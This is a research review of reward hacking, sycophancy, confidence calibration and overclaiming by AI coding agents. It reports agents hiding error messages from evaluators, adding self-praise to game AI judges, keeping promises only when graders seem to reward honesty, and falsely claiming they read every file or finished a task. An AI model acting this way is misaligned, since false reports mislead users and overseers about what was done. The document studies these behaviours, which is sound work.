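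Later work found similar weaknesses in language models that act as graders. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe how AI judges can take confident closing language as a sign that an agent has finished its task. They also describe an assistant called SALMON that began adding notes calling its own answers helpful or perfect. Its developers responded with a rule that it should not judge its own performance.

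Confident wording does not always raise a reply's score, though. Yang and colleagues also cite tests by Zheng and colleagues in which a fixed persuasive reply that contained no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4. Replies built to exploit the judge's format did much better. Confident wording may therefore raise a reply's score only when the reply is relevant.

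The same ratings can make a model sycophantic. If raters prefer answers that support their opinions, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the language model learns to agree. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. Their evidence that such a model misleads people is weaker because they instructed the model to deceive participants in that part of the study, as Wen and colleagues note.

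A sycophantic answer is also harder for the user to catch. A user may notice when a confident wrong answer contradicts something they know, but a sycophantic answer repeats a mistake they have already made, so comparing it with their own view will only make them surer of their mistaken opinion.

### Long tasks and the appearance of success

A rater can at least read all of a chatbot's answer, but the person or program grading an agent's work may see only a log or the final summary.

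*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF rewards when the evaluator sees only part of what the agent does. In its main example, an agent installs graphics software and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log doesn't show it, and the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

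Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator values a failure with a visible error at −5, a hidden failure at −8 and no attempt at 0. If the evaluator finds nothing in the log, and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance of no attempt, the average score is 0.1 × −8 = −0.8. This is much higher than −5, so training favours hiding the error even though the evaluator considers hidden failures worse. Showing the error would score higher only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/8, or 62.5%.

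Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent's behaviour makes evaluators overestimate its results more than the truly best behaviour would, and it earns a higher score. When evaluators are too suspicious, an agent may instead print a long log that nobody wants, just to prove that it did the work. They call this overjustification, which means correcting an evaluator's underestimate in a way that makes the real result worse. They prove that if the behaviour that scores best under RLHF differs from the truly best behaviour, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

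The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, evaluators whose choices follow a simple statistical rule, and a log determined entirely by what happened. It also assumes that evaluators don't know exactly how the agent behaves. If they did, and reasoned perfectly, they could allow for hidden errors and the problem would disappear.

Lang and colleagues also ran small simulations, in which the agent switched, exactly where the theory predicted, between hiding errors and installing the software normally. They then built the evaluator's limited view into the training algorithm, which produced the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases, one of them by luck. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information to rule out hiding errors.

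Evidence from large models is more recent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents report work they have not done. It cites Greenblatt's description of agents that oversell incomplete work and aim for "apparent success", and a finding by Højmark and colleagues (2026) that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, even where this favours finishing a task over honesty.

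*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests this sensitivity using snapshots from early and late in the reinforcement learning of models in the line of OpenAI's o3. The researchers made some copies believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership demanded honesty, and made others believe the reverse. In a coding task that tempted the model to break a promise, the late snapshot's rate of promise-breaking fell sharply, to 9%, when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, while the early snapshot's behaviour changed only slightly. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model had to report false numbers to succeed.

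This result is closer to real products than the simulations are, but it shows how models act on beliefs that researchers gave them and doesn't identify which rewards made the late snapshot so sensitive. It suggests that good results on an honesty test may be fragile, because a model might keep its promises only when it infers that honesty counts towards its score.

An automatic grader that credits a report of success without checking the work can miss a false report, as can an evaluator reading a log. Yang and colleagues describe a case from Qwen-AgentWorld in which developers trained a model to predict the output of software tools. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, and an AI judge scored these predictions higher although they were no more accurate. The same process may explain the false reports that coding agents give in ordinary work, but this is still an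 inference. Yang and colleagues say only that training on such feedback may reinforce those reports.

### Whether different scoring would be enough

Kalai and colleagues want to change the tests that developers already care about, instead of adding more tests for hallucination. They propose an "open rubric", which includes the scoring rule with each question, so that a model could guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

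They tried it on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with four models from 2025. They also added a simple check, in which a model answered twice and declined if its answers were inconsistent. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
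| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When no rule was stated, the check reduced wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. The check raised every score when the rule was stated. The column with no penalty is not quite a fair comparison, because the models there chose the better of their two answers instead of declining.

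The experiment shows that a different scoring rule can reward a fix that scoring by accuracy penalises. It does not show that models trained under the new rule would learn when to decline. Telling these models the rule did not make them cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be, so tests that state a rule for this differ from ordinary use. Their three categories (right, wrong and declined) also ignore how serious an error is and leave out partial doubt, such as "I would guess". Better search tools would not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong scoring would still reward a guess when a search failed.

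A penalty also works only if the grader finds the errors. Suppose the penalty is 3 points, but the grader misses 65% of wrong answers and gives them the full 1 point. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' first question-answering case approved wrong outputs about that often after RLHF. A wrong answer then loses an average of only 0.35 × 3 − 0.65 × 1 = 0.4 points, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above about 29%, instead of the intended 75%. If the grader missed 75% of errors, wrong answers would lose nothing on average, and any guess with some chance of being right would raise the expected score.

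Changing the scoring should therefore help most on questions with a reliable answer key. Several of the tests that Kalai and colleagues surveyed use language models as graders, which may sometimes mark a bluff as correct when it is wrong.

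## Whether a system can tell when it will fail

A system that makes mistakes would do less harm if it flagged its doubtful answers, because people could check those and accept the rest. Developers can estimate a model's confidence from its internal probabilities or ask the model for a percentage. A useful estimate needs both calibration and discrimination, and a system can have either without the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, and discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures.

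### Measuring calibration and discrimination

To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |a_b − c_b|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, a_b is the share of those answers that were correct, and c_b is their average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

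The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Steyvers and colleagues used it to compare models with their readers, and on it guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The formula compares every success with every failure:

AUROC = (pairs in which the success has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

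The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

where c_i is the confidence on task i, and y_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The systems in this table each attempt 100 tasks and succeed on 70:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
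| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 95% every time | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 95% on every success, 85% on every failure | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 90% on 60 tasks (54 succeed), 40% on 40 tasks (16 succeed) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

A system that assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors. Someone with time to check 30 answers would have to pick them at random and would catch about 9 of the 30 failures. The system that assigns either 95% or 85% has the worst calibration in the table, but checking every answer marked 85% would catch all 30 failures. The two systems have almost the same Brier score, so that score alone isn't enough to tell which one would help.

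Poor calibration is also easier to fix than an inability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Using a record of past results, a developer can convert the system's 85% confidence scores to 0% and its 95% scores to 100%. No conversion can help the system that always gives 70%, because all its answers would still have the same score.

### Predictions before, during and after a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success on each before attempting it. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. More capable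 models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

Barkan and colleagues then followed ten models through 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as the work went on, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. These models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step.

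Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found larger errors on 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. One agent wrote each repair. A second agent, built on the same model, could read the code but not run it, and estimated the repair's chance of success.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
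|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were slightly worse at telling successful repairs from failed ones after seeing the finished repair, although with 100 tasks these differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. Before starting one change to a web browser, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success and named the detail most likely to go wrong. After the work, the estimate was 82% because the logic "seems sound", but the repair failed.

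Estimates made partway through a task were no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its true success rate. It fell slightly more on the tasks that the agent went on to solve.

Small models can overestimate their abilities even more. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before they acted. On the easier of two benchmarks, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On one task, both models estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

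Recent models differ in whether they overrate their own work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mainly studied how well agents manage their working time, but it also had agents score their own attempts to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The true score was the share of hidden tests the new program passed. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points, and their ratings barely correlated with the true scores. In a second study, GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, giving ratings in the mid-90s to several runs that scored below 50%, while Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. The second study asked for the rating in a separate message after the work ended, so the newer models may not be the only reason its results differed from the first study's.

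A system's choices can also reveal how well it assesses itself. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small open models could choose, before attempting a question, between solving it and passing it to a stronger system, and compared each choice with the model's results over five attempts. Without further training, the models tended to keep questions they could not solve, and prompting alone did not make their choices reliable.

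### Explaining the conflicting results

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, but not on GAIA, which requires web research and work with files. On GAIA, it had worsened in some of the newest models.

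These findings conflict less than they seem to, because calibration can improve a good deal and still be poor. The timing of the confidence estimates doesn't seem to explain the remaining conflict. Rabanser and colleagues asked for estimates after the work, but Kaddour and colleagues found that the GPT and Claude models were more overconfident after the work than before it.

Task difficulty may explain more. If a model always estimates its chance of success at 80%, it is overconfident by 5 points on tasks where it succeeds 75% of the time and by 53 points on tasks where it succeeds 27% of the time. Its calibration will therefore appear to improve as its abilities grow, even if it never learns which of its answers to doubt. Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.5. Rabanser and colleagues found stronger calibration in Claude models on both of their benchmarks, but Opus 4.5's estimates on the software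 repairs were 34 points too high.

But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. When Suvarna and colleagues tested another small model, Tmax-9B, on a harder benchmark, its success rate fell by about 24 points. Its overconfidence rose by only 2 points, because its predictions fell almost as much as its success rate.

Faulty answer keys can also make calibration look worse than it is. An agent looks overconfident if it solves a task and the key marks the solution wrong. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Predictability scores then improved for almost every agent, with the clearest gain in calibration. The coding studies judge success with software tests, so faulty tests could explain some of the overconfidence they report.

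The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, calibration error across all tasks fell from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line repair to a library catalogue an 85% chance of success, but the repair failed. The reviewer told to look for bugs had noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the repair a 25% chance.

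For GPT, however, this instruction lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad repairs. A standard statistical rescaling of the original estimates did much better, reducing the calibration error to 0.01. Since rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, their AUROC would stay at 0.58. The rescaled estimates would be almost perfectly calibrated but give a reviewer little help in choosing which repairs to check.

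In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, effort, ability and several other qualities from 1 to 10. Ratings of effort or ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised AUROC by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points, but this exaggerates the gain because the best rating was chosen after seeing the results. Effort was most informative on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were more informative on recall tasks.

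None of these studies varied the task, the timing and the wording together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Calibration on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence of calibration on another. There is even weaker evidence for better discrimination, which is what a person needs when choosing what to check.

### Declining to answer

The simplest use of a confidence estimate is abstention, which means declining to answer or act, or passing the case to someone else, when success is too uncertain. The developer sets a confidence threshold, and the system handles only the cases that score above it. Coverage is the share of cases it handles.

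Suppose a system would get 85 of 100 questions right, but it answers only the 70 it is most confident about and gets 4 of those wrong. Its error rate is then 4/70, or 5.7%, at 70% coverage. By declining the other 30 questions, it avoided 11 errors but also withheld 19 correct answers. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, declining 30 questions would leave the error rate at about 15%. A higher confidence threshold might reduce errors further, but people would have to handle more cases. An error rate reported without coverage is misleading, because a system that answers only one very easy question can have an error rate of zero.

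Barkan and colleagues tested abstention by offering models a series of nine programming contracts. Success earned $1, failure cost $1 and declining cost nothing, so a model should have accepted any contract it had a better than 50% chance of completing. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given the estimates of success they stated, but those estimates were too high.

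Claude 3.5 Sonnet had some ability to tell good contracts from bad ones, but it could not benefit from this while it accepted nearly all of them. After a few contracts, it was accepting only about half, and its profits rose even though its ability to tell them apart had not improved. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and earned about nothing.

A confidence threshold can't catch failures when a model is highly confident whether or not it succeeded. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's confidence estimates after it attempted a repair were close to 100% for both good and bad repairs, so almost any threshold would let most of the failures through. A threshold that works on familiar tasks can also fail on new ones, because a model may be just as confident on a kind of task it has never done successfully.

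### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. The developer starts with n past questions whose answers are known. For each one, the developer calculates a misfit score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The scores go in order from lowest to highest, and the score in position k becomes the cut-off, where

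k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

and α is the share of misses that the developer will accept. For a new question, the set includes every answer whose misfit score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 past questions and a 10% miss rate, k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.8, the set includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. As long as the new question resembles the past ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which would put the right answer in the set.

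The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be larger. A product could act when the set contains one answer and ask a person when it contains several. But the 90% is an average over all questions, and it isn't guaranteed for the sets with one answer or for any particular kind of question. For example, the sets might contain the right answer for 78 of 80 routine questions but only 12 of 20 unusual ones, which is still 90 out of 100.

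The method also depends on future cases resembling past ones. If a shop launches a new product, half of its customers' questions may soon be about that product. If only half of the sets for these new questions contain the right answer, the overall rate falls from 90% to 70%. The method does not detect this drop, so it goes unnoticed until someone checks the new answers.

The guarantee still allows confident errors. If the model gives 99% of its probability to a wrong answer, the set in this example will contain only that answer, and the case counts towards the 10% of permitted misses. Free text is harder to handle because nobody can list every possible answer. Developers can sample candidates from the model, but the set can't include a right answer that the model never produced.

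### Agreement between repeated answers

A model that makes up an answer often makes up a different one next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Self-consistency uses this by asking the same question several times and taking the share of answers that agree as a measure of confidence. Semantic entropy first groups together answers that mean the same thing, and then calculates

entropy = −Σ p_k × ln(p_k)

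where p_k is the share of answers in group k. Five matching answers give an entropy of 0, a split of four and one gives 0.50, and five different answers give 1.61.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues compared both methods on mathematics questions, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They measured how well each method separated questions the model could solve from those it could not, using macro F1, which weights both groups equally and has a maximum of 1. The model's own untrained choices scored 0.51, self-consistency over five answers scored 0.78, and semantic entropy scored 0.75. These are good results for methods that need no training, but generating five answers takes about five times as much computation as generating one.

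Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree can't expose an error it makes every time. If a model gets 15 questions wrong and gives the same wrong answer every time to 9 of them, even a rule requiring unanimous agreement will accept those 9 answers. Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Before any work began, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested made the same forecast, success or failure, for 87% of the repairs. Only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

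Repeated attempts are also harder to compare when the output is a program or a series of actions, because two very different programs can both be correct, so a person or a system has to judge which attempt succeeded. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each task 32 times, and 42% of the attempts succeeded on average. A perfect judge could have found a successful attempt for 85% of the tasks. When Qwen3.5-9B chose among its own attempts, its choices succeeded 54% of the time, while GLM-5.2's choices from the same attempts succeeded 65% of the time. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of the 32 attempts as successes when only one had worked.

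### Training that scores confidence

Developers can also make stated confidence part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, with the reward

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the Brier score for one answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

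p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The model's average score is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p, which gives a score of p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. If that chance is 30%, stating 30% scores 0.09 on average, while stating 90% scores −0.27.

A logarithmic score also rewards honest percentages, but it doesn't work in this way because its penalties have no limit. When it is added to the reward for a correct answer, a system can score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence than by making an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right.

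Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then used similar questions and six unfamiliar datasets to compare it with a copy trained only on correctness.

| Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
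| Similar to training | Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar datasets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar datasets | Correctness and confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy and greatly improved calibration on similar questions. On unfamiliar datasets, stated confidence was still wrong by an average of 21 percentage points. Discrimination declined much less, but at an AUROC of 0.68, a wrong answer still has about a one-in-three chance of receiving more confidence than a right one. This training also doesn't teach a model to decline. The expected reward for an honest attempt is never below zero, so the model will keep answering with low confidence unless the developer adds a confidence threshold for declining.

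Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues trained models to choose between solving a question and passing it on. Reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 0.51 to 0.80 on mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 on science, with almost no loss of problem-solving ability. Training on example choices often worked less well. One version trained this way kept 82.4% of the mathematics questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but it often kept the wrong ones, so only 79.0% of its choices were correct. If it had kept every question, 81.8% of its choices would have been correct.

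The researchers also defined a solvable question generously. A mathematics question counted as solvable if the model answered it correctly once in five attempts, so a model could correctly choose to solve a question and then fail on most attempts. The model is trained to choose based on whether it can solve a question at all, but a user who gets only one answer needs to know how reliably it can.

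Like penalties for wrong answers, both kinds of training depend on a grader that finds the errors. If human raters approve convincing mistakes, a model's confidence could come to match its chance of winning approval rather than its chance of being right.

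## Reports that claim more work than was done

Even an agent that can't predict whether it will succeed could report accurately what it did, because it has a record of its own actions. Accurate reports matter more as tasks get longer, because users largely rely on them to decide what to inspect, accept or send back. If the work continues in a new session, the next agent often starts from the same report. A false statement in it can survive for a long time because, as Yang and colleagues point out in their study of coding agents' reports, whoever continues the work will read the report instead of retracing the actions behind it.

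An agent overclaims when it reports an action or a level of completion that its own transcript contradicts. Saying it read a file it never opened is an overclaim even if its conclusions are right, but admitting it did half the job is not. A reader can catch an overclaim by checking the agent's records, while catching a factual error, such as a wrong birthday, requires outside information. Overclaiming also differs from sycophancy, because it can happen when the user has expressed no opinion for the agent to repeat. Planned deception is a more serious charge, and researchers who study it usually give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to hide. Proving it requires evidence of intent, which isn't needed to show that an agent overclaimed.

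### Counting the files an agent opened

Smyth and colleagues built a test called OverclaimBench from five long but feasible review jobs. Agents had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the configuration of a cloud system (100), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221), check a collection of mathematical proofs (240) and turn a software team's backlog into a work plan (519). The files for each job fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight commercial models tested. The instructions were neutral and asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review.

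The commercial models ran in their developers' harnesses, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code. There were 1,140 runs in total.

Software then searched each transcript for lines that appeared in only one file. If at least one such line had reached the agent through a tool, the agent had "touched" that file. A file name alone did not count, but one line out of hundreds did, so the measure is generous. It also counted files read by subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to do part of the work.

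The researchers planted one to four defects in each job, such as a fraud alarm with its automatic response switched off. Before the runs, they listed every line an agent would need to see to find each defect. They also confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it no longer did once they fixed the defect.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
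|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and the agent said so | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and the agent did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, but the agent claimed to have read everything | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if the agent either hid a gap in coverage by not mentioning it or falsely claimed full coverage. Of the 774 incomplete runs, 80.4% produced a misleading report, and 52.8% produced a report with an explicit false claim.

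In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof, reported that it had read all 240 in full, and missed all three faulty ones. Omissions can be harder to spot than false claims because every statement in the report may be true. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had looked inside only 136, and compiling a file does not show the agent its contents. Claude Opus 5 showed that an honest report was possible when it once told the user that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the largest unread group as the main gap in its review.

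Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58.2% of planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted they hadn't read everything missed even more, so the false claim itself did not cause the extra misses. Agents almost never report defects in material they haven't read. The harm comes from telling the user that unread material has been checked.

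Even a true claim of full coverage offers limited assurance. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agents read less than half of the lines. Agents also sometimes misdescribed what they had read. The researchers gave a model just one of the faulty proofs. In the runs where the model approved it, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and said it had checked the argument line by line.

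The next table shows how often each model's incomplete runs were misleading.

| Model | Touched every file | False claim (incomplete runs) | Gap not mentioned (incomplete runs) | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
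| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two jobs) | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

The ranking depends on whether omissions count as faults. Opus 5's reports were misleading least often overall, but Grok-4.6's contained by far the fewest explicit false claims, because they usually didn't mention the files it had skipped.

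### What happens when agents share the work

If agents overclaim because a job is tedious, dividing it among several agents might help. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models in another 1,200 runs, requiring subagents in half and prohibiting them in the rest. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and agents reported 69.6% of the planted defects instead of 49.9%.

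But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the researchers conclude that delegation increases coverage without improving honesty. That is fair, but the percentages describe different sets of runs, because subagents completed many reviews that would otherwise have had gaps. Across all 600 runs, misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. A report picked at random is therefore less likely to be misleading with subagents, but when a review is incomplete, the agent is even less likely to disclose it.

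### How far the test can be trusted

The rates should not be applied to everyday tasks, because the researchers found that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Five jobs are also a small sample, however many times each model repeats them.

Software counted the files, and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the report from each incomplete run disclosed that the work was incomplete. The model received the report and a list of the files the agent had and had not touched. It judged every incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a misleading report contained a false claim or only an omission. This agreement shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still make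 the same mistake eight times. The 80.4% figure depends on the judge's verdicts, while the 32.1% figure for complete coverage comes from the file counts.

### False reports in ordinary programming

Evidence from real work suggests that the problem also occurs outside tests. Yang and colleagues randomly selected sessions from SWE-chat, a collection that programmers agreed to share, and took one work report from each. They compared the claims in each report with the record of the agent's earlier actions. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

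"Unfaithful" is broader than overclaiming. It covers both claims that the records contradict and claims that go beyond what the records establish, so some unfaithful claims may be true. However, the researchers could not settle every claim, and keeping reports with unsettled claims in the total may have lowered the percentage.

To learn what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers also collected cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the fault. They classified 339 such claims, a few of them under more than one heading:

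| Type of fault | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% |
| Wrong account of an action, a number or a check | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% |
| Evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

One agent overstated its success when updating a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a software project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But the pull request came from a contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded its work to the main project instead. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts with newer code. The agent uploaded the work again under the expected name, but still to the main project, so the pull request did not change. Eventually it found the contributor's copy, sent the changes there and confirmed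 that the pull request contained them.

The merged code and the 225 passing tests in this case were real, and they would have reassured most readers. They showed that the code worked but not that it had reached its destination. In another case, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on had run against the previous version.

Correcting a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were 3 messages and 5.6 minutes. These times exclude time spent waiting for the user's next message, so they understate the interruption. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. However, the faulty software may have annoyed them as much as the false report did.

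Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined a much larger collection of 20,574 sessions, which included SWE-chat. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a programmer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. The agent had reported its own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes, broken instructions in 38.33% and misread the programmer's intentions in 26.95%.

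That percentage is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared directly with the 37.24% of reports in the smaller study. It also leaves out every false report that the programmer believed. The two studies are not independent, because Yang and colleagues drew their admitted cases from the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled.

Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of complaints fell, so inaccurate reports did not necessarily become more common. The increase in share was not statistically significant when the researchers analysed agents in code editors and agents on the command line separately, so part of it may reflect a shift towards command-line agents, which have a higher share of these complaints.

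Developers acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that the cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and that the company says Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims to users without checking them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

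### Habit, carelessness or concealment

These counts don't explain why agents make false reports. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of about half of the inaccurate reports from the conversations alone.

Ryan Greenblatt offers one explanation in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026. He argues that agents have learned to seek apparent success, sometimes at the expense of doing the task well. He mainly blames the way developers grade hard-to-check work during training. In his view, the result is a loose collection of habits and self-serving reasoning, with no coherent plan to deceive anyone.

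Greenblatt noticed that agents were most likely to skip the trickier parts of a task, especially when it wasn't obvious right away whether those parts had been done. One agent ran a script to set up new machines, got errors showing that the script had failed, and told him only that the task was done. When he asked about the machines later, it knew about the failure. When he asked an agent whether it had completed all of the instructions, it typically admitted straight away that it had not.

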